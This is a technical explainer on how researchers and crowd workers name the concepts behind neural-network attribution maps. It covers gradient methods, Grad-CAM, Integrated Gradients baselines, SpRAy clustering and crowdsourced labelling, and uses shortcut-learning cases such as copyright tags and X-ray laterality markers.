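# How people identify concepts from the attribution maps of neural networks

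## What does an attribution map show, and what must the viewer supply?

An attribution map is a picture that gives each pixel or region of an input a score for its contribution to a neural network's output. The input is usually an image, and software usually draws the scores over it as colours, with the warmest colours where the contribution was largest. Engineers and scientists use these maps when they want to know why a network gave a particular answer, such as why it labelled a photograph "horse". Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* lists "sensitivity map", "saliency map" and "pixel attribution map" as names for them, and many papers use "heatmap".

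People usually want to get a concept from the map, meaning a property or kind of thing that they can recognise across many images and talk about, such as stripes, a wheel or a watermark. The map holds only numbers and positions, so somebody has to look at the bright positions and decide what the network found there. A reading is this inference from a map to a claim about which concept the network used, and the observer is the person, or the software standing in for a person, that makes it.

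### Classifiers, layers and channels

Most research on attribution maps concerns image classifiers, which take the pixels of an image and return a score for each label on a fixed list. During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, until the scores fit a large collection of labelled examples. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) divides such a model into a feature extractor, which turns the pixels into a more abstract description of the image, and a classifier head, which turns that description into a prediction.

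The extractor is a series of layers, each of which computes its output from that of the previous layer. In a convolutional network, the type used in most early work on attribution maps, each layer slides a set of small filters across its input. Each filter measures how strongly one learned pattern is present at every position, producing a grid of values called a channel. A channel in an early layer may detect edges of a certain slant, while one in a late layer may detect something closer to fur or an eye.

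*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), an early paper on attribution maps, used a network of this kind. The network had five convolutional layers, with 64 filters in the first and 256 in each of the others, and 1,000 outputs, one for each class in its training set of 1.2 million images. The images had only class labels, and training on these doesn't attach words to channels, so a person has to name whatever the network learns to detect between the input pixels and a class such as "Siberian husky".

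### The simplest map

Simonyan and colleagues began with a case in which the answer is obvious. Suppose the score of a class is a weighted sum of the pixel values:

S(I) = w · I + b

Here I is the image written as a list of numbers, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network computes something far more complicated, but a weighted sum approximates it close to any one image, much as a straight line approximates a curve near a point. The weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixel values, which are the rates at which the score would change if each value changed slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes derivatives during training, gives all of them in a single backward pass, so making the map takes very little computation.

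A colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, and therefore three derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues wanted one number per pixel and kept the largest of the three, ignoring its sign:

M = max(|w_red|, |w_green|, |w_blue|)

If a pixel's derivatives are 0.02 for red, −0.05 for green and 0.01 for blue, its value in the map is 0.05. A viewer sees that the pixel is fairly bright, but can't tell that the score was most sensitive to green or that more green would have lowered it. Even for a single pixel, the map shows where the score is sensitive but not which property it is sensitive to.

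The many attribution methods built since then fall into a few families. Gradient methods, like the one above, use derivatives of the score, and some accumulate them over many altered versions of the image. Perturbation methods hide or alter parts of the input and record how much the output changes. *Development of a Prognostic AI-Monitor for Metastatic Urothelial Cancer Patients Receiving Immunotherapy*, for example, describes blanking out one patch of a scan after another. Activation-based methods, of which Grad-CAM is the best known, add up the channels of a late layer into one coarse map, weighting each channel by its importance to the class. Relevance propagation passes the score backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share of it.

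### Where, but not what

*CE-FAM* (2025), which discusses most of these families, notes that despite their differences they share a limit: the maps highlight regions but leave the user to interpret the pixels. In *Beyond Heatmaps*, Hossain, Amirli and colleagues (2026) say that an explanation of a prediction should show which concepts drove it, where they appear and how much each contributed, and that attribution maps show only where.

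*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) presents a map for a photograph that a network classified as a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. The map highlights the bird's head, particularly the black eye and a red stripe. A viewer cannot tell from the map whether the colour of the eye and stripe, their shape, or both were decisive, or how much these parts counted compared with the feathers. Achtibat and colleagues add that maps for bird photographs almost always highlight the head or upper body, whatever the species. A highlighted head is therefore weak evidence for any particular account of how the network told this bird from another.

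Human experts explain a picture by describing its features as well as pointing to them. In *Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning*, Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues (2022) recorded a birdwatcher identifying a Bell's vireo, a small grey songbird, from a photograph. The birdwatcher circled regions, much as an attribution map does, but also described each one: legs thicker than a warbler's, a broken ring around the eye, weak bars on the wing. Without these descriptions, the circles would have taught a novice little.

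Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, compares two attribution maps of one photograph of a dog. One shows the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. Anyone who saw only the husky map would probably find it convincing, since the bright area lies on the dog, but no one would accept the flute map as evidence that the photograph shows a flute. Rudin objects to the habit of publishing maps only for the correct label, because it hides cases like this.

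A map can also highlight an unexpected place when the viewer already knows the concept's name. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examined bird classifiers that first predict named attributes, such as bill shape or wing colour, and then use them to predict the species. When all training images of a species had the same attribute labels, the activity behind an attribute was often concentrated on the head, even for attributes unrelated to the head. The paper takes this as a sign that the network was using other cues that correlate with the species. Without the caption, a viewer would hardly have guessed the attribute from one of these maps, but the caption alone would have given the wrong idea of what the network was doing.

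### Two classifiers, one map

Even a perfect attribution map leaves a gap that the viewer must fill, as a small invented example shows.

Suppose two classifiers score images for the label "tomato", and both use the same spot in the image. Each measures two features there, redness and roundness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and adds them up with different weights:

- Classifier A: score = 0.8 × redness + 0.2 × roundness
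- Classifier B: score = 0.2 × redness + 0.8 × roundness

The attribution map gives the spot the sum of what its features contributed. For a ripe tomato both features are fully present, so the spot receives 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 from classifier A and 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 from classifier B. The rest of the image receives nothing in either case. The two maps are identical, although A is mostly a detector of red things and B mostly a detector of round ones. Other objects at the same spot would expose the difference:

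| Object at the spot | Redness | Roundness | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripe tomato | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Red brick | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Green apple | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Faithfulness is the usual term for how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. The tomato map is fully faithful because the spot did contribute exactly 1.0. The viewer would also need to know how that total was split, but the addition has removed this information. Achtibat and colleagues similarly describe real attribution maps as a superposition of many decision processes inside the model.

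The example is deliberately extreme. In a real photograph, the tomato's roundness depends on its outline and its redness on its whole surface, so a sharp enough map might show a ring for classifier B and a disc for classifier A. That would be a useful hint, but the viewer would still have to guess that the ring stands for shape rather than, say, the contrast between red and the background.

When two classifiers depend on different parts of an image, their maps differ. *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction* (2018) describes a hypothetical data set in which every image consists of two identical copies side by side. One classifier uses only the left copy and another only the right, and each map highlights the half its classifier uses. Pazzani and colleagues found a similar difference in practice between two networks trained on the same bird photographs and differing only in their random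 starting weights. The Grad-CAM maps showed that each network relied on a different one of the two field marks that birdwatchers use to identify the species. Maps can therefore distinguish networks that use different locations, but not networks that use the same location for different reasons.

### When the place is nearly enough

Having to identify the concept behind a highlighted area matters more for some questions than for others. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) had 1,150 online participants study a classifier's answers, with or without attribution maps, and then predict its answers on new images. One classifier separated huskies from wolves and relied mainly on the background, snow or grass, rather than the animal. In the last of three sessions, participants who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted its answers correctly 84.1% of the time,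 compared with 62.9% for those who had seen no maps. When the map highlights the snow around a wolf, the viewer has few concepts to choose from. On a set of everyday photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, half of which the classifier had got wrong, none of the six attribution methods improved on having no map. Colin and colleagues report that the difficulty of identifying "what" features lie behind a decision seems to predict such failures better than measures of faithfulness do.

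Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that each input in a patient's health record already has a name, so a high score on "glucose" needs little interpretation. A pixel, by contrast, has no meaning on its own. They write that when a map highlights part of a scan and a doctor sees a kidney there, the doctor cannot be sure that the system recognises a kidney too.

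Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) observe in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* that attribution maps usually fail to show general properties of an image, such as its overall quality, because these properties do not belong to individual pixels. They suspect that a map may even draw people's attention away from such properties and towards whatever it highlights.

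### The four steps of a reading

A sentence like "the network recognises flickers by their red stripe" sounds like a description of the map. It contains four separate claims:

1. These pixels mattered.
2. This property of them mattered.
3. The property is an instance of this concept.
4. The model uses the concept in general.

The claim closest to what an attribution map shows is that the highlighted pixels mattered. Even this claim requires the viewer to trust the method and decide what "mattered" means. In the gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues, a high value marks a pixel where a small change would affect the score a lot. Such pixels are not necessarily the ones that made the score high.

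To claim that a particular property mattered, the viewer has to choose among the properties that the marked pixels share with other images, such as colour, texture, shape and position relative to other parts. The map does not help with this choice, as the tomato example showed. Achtibat and colleagues describe three portraits that a network had sorted into three age groups. The map marks the eye region in all three. Using a further method that examines individual channels, they concluded that the network had responded to large irises and round eyes in the child, to the visible white of the eye and the eyebrows in the young adult, and to heavy wrinkles and pronounced tear sacs in the oldest face. A viewer with only the maps could easily have given the same explanation for all three.

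When viewers call the property an instance of a concept, they apply a human category whose boundaries the network may not share. *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a clinician who sees maps that highlight build-ups of fat in the liver and concludes that the model has learned to detect fatty liver, a condition the clinician knows well. The network may instead have learned to detect a brightness or texture that accompanies the condition in its training images but also appears elsewhere. Sometimes viewers cannot find a category that fits. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, physicians looked at maps for a model that inferred a patient's sex from an electrocardiogram. They could see which stretches the maps marked but could not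 define any clinically meaningful waveform to which the model consistently responded. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) separately scores how accurately people locate the features of vision models and how accurately they name them. Its examples cover every combination of success and failure, including features that people could locate but not name.

The general claim goes furthest beyond the map, because a map belongs to one image and the claim covers images nobody has looked at yet. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* remarks that many interpretability methods build intuition from individual examples, which makes it easy to generalize without noticing. Cinà and colleagues (2023) write out such a claim for an example model that sorts road scenes into safe and dangerous. They hypothesize that whenever an image contains both a pedestrian and a zebra crossing, the model attaches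 considerable importance to the crossing, and they define "considerable" as at least 80% of the attribution falling inside a box around it. Anyone with labelled images can then count how often this holds, but the count only measures where the attribution falls. A network that responds to any pattern of bright and dark bars on a road would pass just as well as one that responds to crossings, and telling them apart would require an image with such bars but no crossing.

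## How do researchers get from maps to a named concept?

The simplest way to name a concept is to look through attribution maps one at a time and note what they highlight. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) did this with networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. According to an account by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), they already suspected that such networks were flawed. Several published systems had trained on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, even in the lettering on the films, would therefore predict the diagnosis perfectly. Such a difference is a shortcut feature, which predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what defines the class.

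DeGrave and colleagues trained their own networks in the same way. One training set combined positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites with negative X-rays from a single American hospital. The networks did well on new X-rays from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals.

To find out what the networks had learned, the team made maps with Expected Gradients, a gradient method that compares each X-ray with many others, in this case negative ones. Some maps highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look. Many also highlighted laterality markers, the letters that show which side of the patient is which, or arrows drawn on the published images. Other highlighted regions included the image edges, the shoulders, the heart's outline, and the diaphragm (the muscle below the lungs). In one positive X-ray, the diaphragm was the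 only highlighted region.

A letter in the corner of an X-ray has no medical meaning, so a letter that is bright in the map needs little interpretation. The diaphragm required more judgement. The authors took it as a sign of the patient's position and the direction of the rays through the body, because radiologists do not routinely check the diaphragm for COVID-19. This argument relied on medical knowledge and on what the authors knew about their data, since the map itself does not show whether a diaphragm is badly positioned or diseased.

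The team also used evidence other than maps, training generative networks to alter negative X-rays until they resembled positive ones, and vice versa. These networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which can be real evidence of the disease, but they also often added or removed laterality markers and changed the brightness of the borders. Average images of each source showed similar differences. Such comparisons show which features a classifier could use, but a further step is needed to show that it uses them.

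For that step the researchers made an intervention, a deliberate change to the input to test whether the output changes as it should if a reading is correct. They swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 in the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million in the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the positive image's odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's odds more. In another test they moved the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive ones, and the odds rose by a factor of about 700. The readings about markers and shoulders therefore have better support than the one about the diaphragm.

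Some shortcuts would be hard to find by looking for bright spots in the maps. The researchers showed that networks can learn to recognise a patient's sex from X-rays and can still do so on X-rays from new hospitals. If more men than women in the data have COVID-19, sex will help to predict the disease, but it isn't located in any single part of the image.

### Sorting maps into clusters

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out that inspecting maps one by one can never show that a model consistently avoids shortcuts, because each map belongs to one image. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) proposed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), a way to examine a whole data set. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's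 reactions.

SpRAy works as follows:

1. Software makes a map for every image of a class by relevance propagation.
2. It shrinks all maps to the same small size, 20 × 20 in the main experiments.
3. It links each map to the few maps most similar to it.
4. It looks for groups of maps with many links inside the group and few to the outside.
5. A person looks at the groups and decides what each has in common.

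The word "spectral" refers to the way the software finds the groups. It writes the links as a matrix W, with a 1 wherever two maps are linked and a 0 elsewhere. A second matrix, D, has each map's number of links on its diagonal. The software then computes the eigenvalues of

L = D − W

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups. Suppose there are six maps, three with a bright corner and three with a bright centre, and each is linked to the other two of its kind. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, so there are two groups. If one link connects the groups, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is now exactly zero, but the jump after the second value, called an eigengap, still indicates two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of L, to which the same reasoning applies. They did not explain why they preferred this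 kind of clustering, but *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* suggests that one reason may be that it works well on irregularly shaped clusters.

### The horse and the copyright tag

The best-known example concerns photographs of horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 images that researchers had used for years to compare classifiers. It involved a Fisher vector classifier rather than a deep network. This older type of classifier measures local edge patterns with fixed formulas, summarises them for the whole image and for several parts of it, and computes a weighted sum of the results. Relevance propagation also works for these models.

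Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the Fisher vector classifier with a deep network trained for the same task. The two performed almost equally well on horses, with an average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks the right images above the wrong ones) of 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the network. But the network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner of the photograph, which contained a small copyright tag. The researchers then checked the data and found more of these tags, which nobody had noticed when setting up the benchmark. They appeared on about a fifth of the horse images, which came from the same online picture collection.

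They then removed the tag from a horse photograph, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, whereas the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse". The first edit shows that the classifier needed the tag to recognise the horse in that photograph, and the second shows that the tag could produce the output "horse" when no horse was present.

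People had found the copyright tag by looking at individual maps before SpRAy existed. When the team ran SpRAy on the maps of the horse images, it produced four clusters. The team described the classifier as detecting a horse and rider in one cluster and hurdles and other riding equipment in another. The remaining two clusters both contained copyright tags, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones.

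Lapuschkin and colleagues write that SpRAy summarises the classifier's strategies "without any human interaction". The software does group the maps automatically, but the researchers supplied the names "copyright tag" and "hurdle". The groups also do not correspond exactly to concepts. Because the software compares maps position by position, it can separate two groups when the same object appears in different places, as with the two tag clusters, and a person has to recognise that they belong together. It can also put different concepts in one group if they occupy the same place, as redness and roundness did in the tomato example.

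SpRAy revealed a cue that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. The deep network accepted only square images, so they had padded the others by repeating the pixels at the border. In photographs of aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network had learned to use as evidence for "aeroplane". A separate cluster among the aeroplane maps drew the researchers' attention to the strips, and changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

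### SpRAy in medical imaging

Medical researchers still use the method. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applied it to classifiers of brain scans and concluded that skull-stripping, a routine step in which software removes everything but the brain from a scan, gives the classifiers a shortcut. As with the aeroplanes, the suspicious feature came from the preparation of the images. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) used a similar procedure but also warped the maps to fit a standard brain, so that the same position in two maps stands for roughly the same part of the anatomy. This should prevent a split like the one between upright and wide horse photographs. Both studies averaged the maps in each cluster so that a person could inspect one picture per cluster.

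Software can also cluster relevance scores from inside a network, where each score belongs to a channel instead of a pixel. These clusters depend less on where a feature appears in the image. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) notes that with either kind of score, a person still has to judge whether an unusual cluster reflects a valid or spurious strategy.

### Collecting words from a crowd

In all of these studies, the researchers named the concepts themselves. In *What do You Mean?*, Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021) designed a procedure called SECA, in which crowd workers name them instead. The team considered using software, but the image segmentation tools they tried would mark an ambulance as a single object and label it a bus, when the classifier was probably using smaller parts, such as stripes or a flashing light.

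Researchers start with a random sample of images and a gradient map for each. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, draw boxes around the highlighted things and enter single words for each thing's type and attributes, such as colour or texture. For a highlighted cross on an ambulance, a worker might enter "cross" and "blue". Three workers see each set of ten images, and in the study they took an average of 28 minutes per set.

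A concept label is a word or phrase that an observer attaches to a highlighted region. Because workers choose their own words, software then corrects the spelling and groups words with similar meanings, such as "belly" and "stomach". It uses only the words, so it grouped a lobster's "antenna" with words about telecommunications. The workers never discuss their answers, and there is no vote. All their labels go into a table with one row per image and one column per concept, where each cell records whether any worker found that concept in a highlighted area of that image.

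A chi-square test then checks whether each concept is statistically independent of the classifier's predictions. For concepts that are not, a number called Cramér's V measures the strength of the association from 0 to 1. Suppose a classifier labels 150 images "ambulance" and 150 "van", and workers find a highlighted stripe in 90 of the ambulances and 15 of the vans. If stripes were unrelated to the prediction, one would expect 52.5 in each group. The chi-square statistic for this table is 82.4, far more than chance would explain, and

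V = √(82.4 / 300) ≈ 0.52

The same calculation works for combinations, such as a stripe together with a side window, or for the absence of a concept.

Balayn and colleagues checked the procedure with planted features, which experimenters train a model to use so that they know the correct interpretation. In one case they printed a date on photographs of pedestrians of one sex, and a date and time on those of the other. The labels "hour" and "minute" ranked highest, with a V of 0.93. The result is weaker evidence because the researchers labelled the maps for this experiment themselves and knew what they had planted.

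In one study, researchers compared their own concept labels with those of crowd workers for a network that sorted images into lobsters, great white sharks and tench, a freshwater fish. They had trained the network further in a way that should make it rely on backgrounds. The workers' labels included most of the expected concepts: water for sharks, plates for lobsters, and grass, trees and human body parts for tench. In a strict comparison at the finest level of detail, however, only 48% of the crowd's concepts matched one of the researchers' concepts, and the crowd found 61% of the researchers' concepts. The researchers attribute most of the mismatch to vocabulary. For example, they had written "shellfish" where workers wrote "oyster" or "shrimp", and some workers distinguished dorsal from caudal fins where the researchers had only "fin".

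The level of detail in the labels can also change the conclusion. When the parts of a shark were labeled separately, none had a V much above 0.65, which was lower than the 0.74 of the background concepts. Combining the parts into a single "shark" concept raised its V to 0.83. Two analysts could therefore use the same maps and disagree about whether the network relied mostly on the background or on the animal.

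A concept can also be associated with the prediction because it is close to something else in the image. In one experiment with printed text, "coat" passed the chi-square test, though with a Cramér's V of only 0.19. Coats were next to the text, and the maps were not precise enough to exclude them.

### Asking a crowd for a verdict

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) asked workers the narrower question of whether the highlighted thing belonged to the object. Each of their maps showed where a single channel was active, whereas a SECA map covers everything that contributed to a prediction.

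The researchers used a network trained to withstand small, deliberate distortions of its input, because earlier work had found that channels in such networks often correspond to things people can recognise. The last layer before the class scores had 2,048 channels, too many to inspect for every class. So for each class, they multiplied each channel's average activation by the weight connecting it to the class score, and kept the five channels with the highest results. Doing this for 232 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet gave 1,160 class-channel pairs.

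For each pair, workers saw five reference images, which are examples chosen to show what an internal part of the network responds to. These were the images that activated the channel most among those the network had assigned to the class. Below these were the same images with the active regions highlighted, and versions that software had altered to activate the channel even more. The altered images were meant to help when the highlighting covered several things. In one example, it covered both a cougar and some wires in front of it, and the altered image showed that the channel responded to the wires. Workers seem to have rarely used the altered images. Their explanations used the word "highlighted" more than 1,200 times and "amplified", the word for the altered images, only 29 times.

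The workers also saw the name and definition of the class, with three ordinary photographs of it. They chose whether the highlighted thing was part of the main object, a separate object or background, then gave a reason and rated their confidence. Five of the 205 workers judged each pair. Singla and Feizi counted the feature as core if most of the five chose the main object, and as spurious if most chose "separate object" or "background".

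By this rule, 160 of the 1,160 features were spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. For example, fingers were a spurious feature for "band aid", and all five features were spurious for each of "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt". These numbers depend on the wording of the question. The first version defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the label, and workers called a dog's limbs spurious because a dog is still recognisable without visible limbs. The final version asked whether the feature was part of the object's definition.

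Workers had judged each feature from only five images. To test whether their judgements held for more images, the authors selected, for each spurious channel, the 65 images of the class that activated it most. They showed workers the five strongest and the five weakest of these and asked whether the same thing was highlighted in both sets. For 152 of the 160 features, most workers said it was. This supports applying the judgements to the 65 images, about 5% of the training images for the class, but not to images that activate the channel less.

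The researchers also tested how much other networks depended on the highlighted regions by adding random noise to them. An ordinary network recognised 95.4% of drakes (male ducks) in the original images. Noise in any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise in core regions, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Across all classes, four ordinary networks lost about as much accuracy from noise in spurious regions as from noise in core ones. The test confirms that the regions matter to these networks, but it doesn't show which properties of the regions matter, because noise disturbs all of those properties at once.

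Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss features without a clear location, such as a person's sex or race. They also found more spurious features among the fourth- and fifth-ranked channels than among the top three, so studying ten channels per class would probably have revealed more of them.

### Where the procedures leave room for judgement

| Study | Who chooses the images? | Who supplies the words? | How is disagreement settled? |
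|---|---|---|---|
| DeGrave and colleagues | The researchers | The researchers, using medical knowledge | No stated rule |
| Lapuschkin and colleagues | Software groups all maps of a class | The researchers, after viewing the groups | No stated rule |
| Balayn and colleagues | Random sampling | Crowd workers, in their own words | Software merges similar words and keeps the rest |
| Singla and Feizi | Software picks the images that activate a channel most | The researchers write three possible answers and workers choose | Majority of five workers |

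The conclusions researchers can draw depend on which images they examine. A random sample, as in SECA, lets them estimate how often a concept appears in the highlighted areas. The five images that activate a channel most are easier to interpret, because whatever the channel detects is likely to be prominent in them, but they don't reliably show how the channel behaves on a typical image. SpRAy clusters the maps for every image of a class, but a small group of unusual maps may not form its own cluster.

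The two crowd studies handle disagreement in opposite ways. SECA keeps different descriptions unless the software classes them as similar, so it preserves both unusual observations and mistakes. The majority rule in *Salient ImageNet* always gives a clear result, since five workers cannot split evenly between "core" and "spurious", but it can hide a lot of doubt. If two workers chose "main object", two chose "background" and one chose "separate object", the feature would count as spurious even though no single answer had a majority.

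Even when workers all vote the same way, their explanations may not produce a concept label. For one ruffed grouse channel, all five workers voted for "main object". Two explained that the highlighting was on the feathers, one named the wing, and another named the bird. The fifth wrote only that all the red parts were within the object.

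## Does the choice of attribution method change the concept found?

DeGrave and colleagues found the laterality markers with Expected Gradients, and Lapuschkin and colleagues found the copyright tags with relevance propagation. Other methods might have highlighted different parts of the same images and led the researchers to name different concepts.

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) apply their method of the same name to a photograph of a cat and a dog. For the class "tiger cat", it produces a soft patch of colour over the cat, which they note doesn't make clear why the network chose this particular kind of cat. They then multiply this map by one from Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that draws fine detail. The combined map, Guided Grad-CAM, highlights stripes, pointed ears and eyes. A viewer would probably conclude from the first map alone that the network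 recognised the cat's body, but from the combined map that it recognised the stripes.

### Integrated Gradients and the baseline

A plain gradient map can miss a feature that the network clearly used. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as an input value x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, so the gradient map gives x no credit, although x raised the score from 0 to 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed Integrated Gradients to solve this problem. The method compares the image x with a baseline image x′ that should contain no information, and gives pixel value i the score

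IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

Here F is the network's output. As α goes from 0 to 1, the baseline x′ gradually turns into the image x. Software computes the derivative at 20 to 300 steps, averages the results, and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. The scores of all pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

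The user has to choose the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that shows no object and has a network score close to zero. They use a black image. They add that an image of random noise would also qualify, but that black may give cleaner pictures of edges.

The first factor in the formula has an awkward consequence. If a pixel is black and the baseline is black, x_i − x′_i is zero, and so is the pixel's score, however strongly the network responds to it. An invented example shows how this can mislead an observer. Suppose a network detects dark objects on light backgrounds by subtracting the brightness of an object pixel, p, from that of a background pixel, q:

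F = q − p

Brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. For a black cat in front of a white wall, p = 0 and q = 1, so F = 1. The derivative is −1 for the cat pixel and 1 for the wall pixel everywhere, which makes the scores easy to compute:

| Baseline | Score at baseline | Cat pixel | Wall pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | (0 − 0) × (−1) = 0 | (1 − 0) × 1 = 1 |
| Mid-grey | 0 | (0 − 0.5) × (−1) = 0.5 | (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.5 |
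| White | 0 | (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1 | (1 − 1) × 1 = 0 |

The network seems to ignore the cat and respond to the wall with the black baseline, and to do the opposite with the white one. Yet the network's score is zero for all three baselines, and each pair of attributions adds up to 1, as completeness requires. A black baseline can also hide the importance of any black tyre, pupil or nose in a photograph.

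The baseline also affects whether a pixel seems to count for or against a class. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black baseline when they applied their method to a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. The lesions received negative scores inside and positive scores at their edges, and the researchers concluded that the network focuses on the boundaries. If a model only computed a weighted sum of pixels, changing the baseline from black to white would reverse the sign of every grey pixel's score. Real networks are more complex, but it would be sensible to repeat such an analysis with a second baseline before naming "lesion boundary" as the concept.

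Sundararajan and colleagues defend their method with axioms, which are properties that any good attribution method should have. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that only this method satisfies the axioms, and proves four new versions of the claim. Even so, axioms of this kind constrain how a method compares an image with a baseline, and the user still has to choose the baseline.

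Reasonable methods can also divide credit differently even when they use the same baseline. Suppose a score equals the smaller of two feature values, which are 1 and 3 in the image and 0 in the baseline. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the feature with value 1, since it alone limits the score. A method that averages over the orders in which the features could be added gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring either answer "somewhat subjective".

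### Grad-CAM and the choice of layer

Grad-CAM needs no baseline. It uses the channels of one layer, usually the last convolutional one. If A^k_ij is the value of channel k at position (i, j), y is the score of the class, and Z is the number of positions, then

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y / ∂A^k_ij

map = ReLU( Σ_k α_k A^k )

The first line sets each channel's weight to the average rate at which the class score changes with that channel's values. The second line multiplies each channel by its weight and adds the results, and ReLU replaces negative totals with zero.

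Suppose one channel detects fur and has a weight of 0.5 for the class "dog", while another detects snow and has a weight of −0.5. At a position on the dog, where fur is 0.8 and snow is 0.2, the total is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. At a position in the snow, where fur is 0 and snow is 1, the total is −0.5, which the method sets to 0. The snow counts against "dog", but in the map it looks the same as background that the network ignores. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because these probably belong to other classes, and they found that maps without this step sometimes highlighted more than the intended class.

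They chose the last convolutional layer because its channels respond to things such as object parts and still preserve some information about location. In residual networks, a very deep type of convolutional network, maps from earlier layers were much less specific to the class. However, late layers have low resolution. In two of the networks they used, the last convolutional layer had only 14 × 14 positions, so for an input of 224 × 224 pixels, each position corresponds to a block 16 pixels wide, which may contain both a bird's eye and the stripe beside it. Software then smoothly enlarges the map to the size of the photograph, which hides the blocks.

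Two more settings matter for many methods. One is smoothing. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image N times, makes a map of each noisy copy, and averages the maps:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/N) Σ_n E(x + g_n)

E is the underlying method, such as the plain gradient, and g_n is the noise in the nth copy. This removes much of the speckle in gradient maps, but the user has to decide how much noise to add.

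The other setting is the threshold that turns a map of continuous values into a region. To locate an object, Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15% of the map's highest value and drew a box around the largest connected area. Suppose a map has values of 1.0 on a horse's head, 0.4 on the saddle and 0.2 on a fence behind it, with no gaps between them. A 15% threshold outlines all three, while a 50% threshold outlines only the head. An observer who sees only the outline might say "riding scene" at 15% and "horse's head" at 50%.

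### Does the map depend on what the network learned?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed that looking at attribution maps is a poor way to tell which ones are wrong, which makes all these settings matter more. They reasoned that if a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses that knowledge.

The parameter-randomisation test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers closest to the output and working down to the input. For Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, the test had 17 stages. At each stage, a new map of the same image was compared with the original map. The measures of similarity included rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels from least to most important, and SSIM, a standard measure of how alike two pictures are in structure.

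The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially when the weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps barely changed even when every weight was random. The stripes that Guided Grad-CAM highlighted on the tiger cat may therefore come from the photograph rather than from anything the network had learned about cats.

For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. The rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. When they ignored the signs, the maps remained similar, and the bird's outline was still visible in them after several stages of randomisation.

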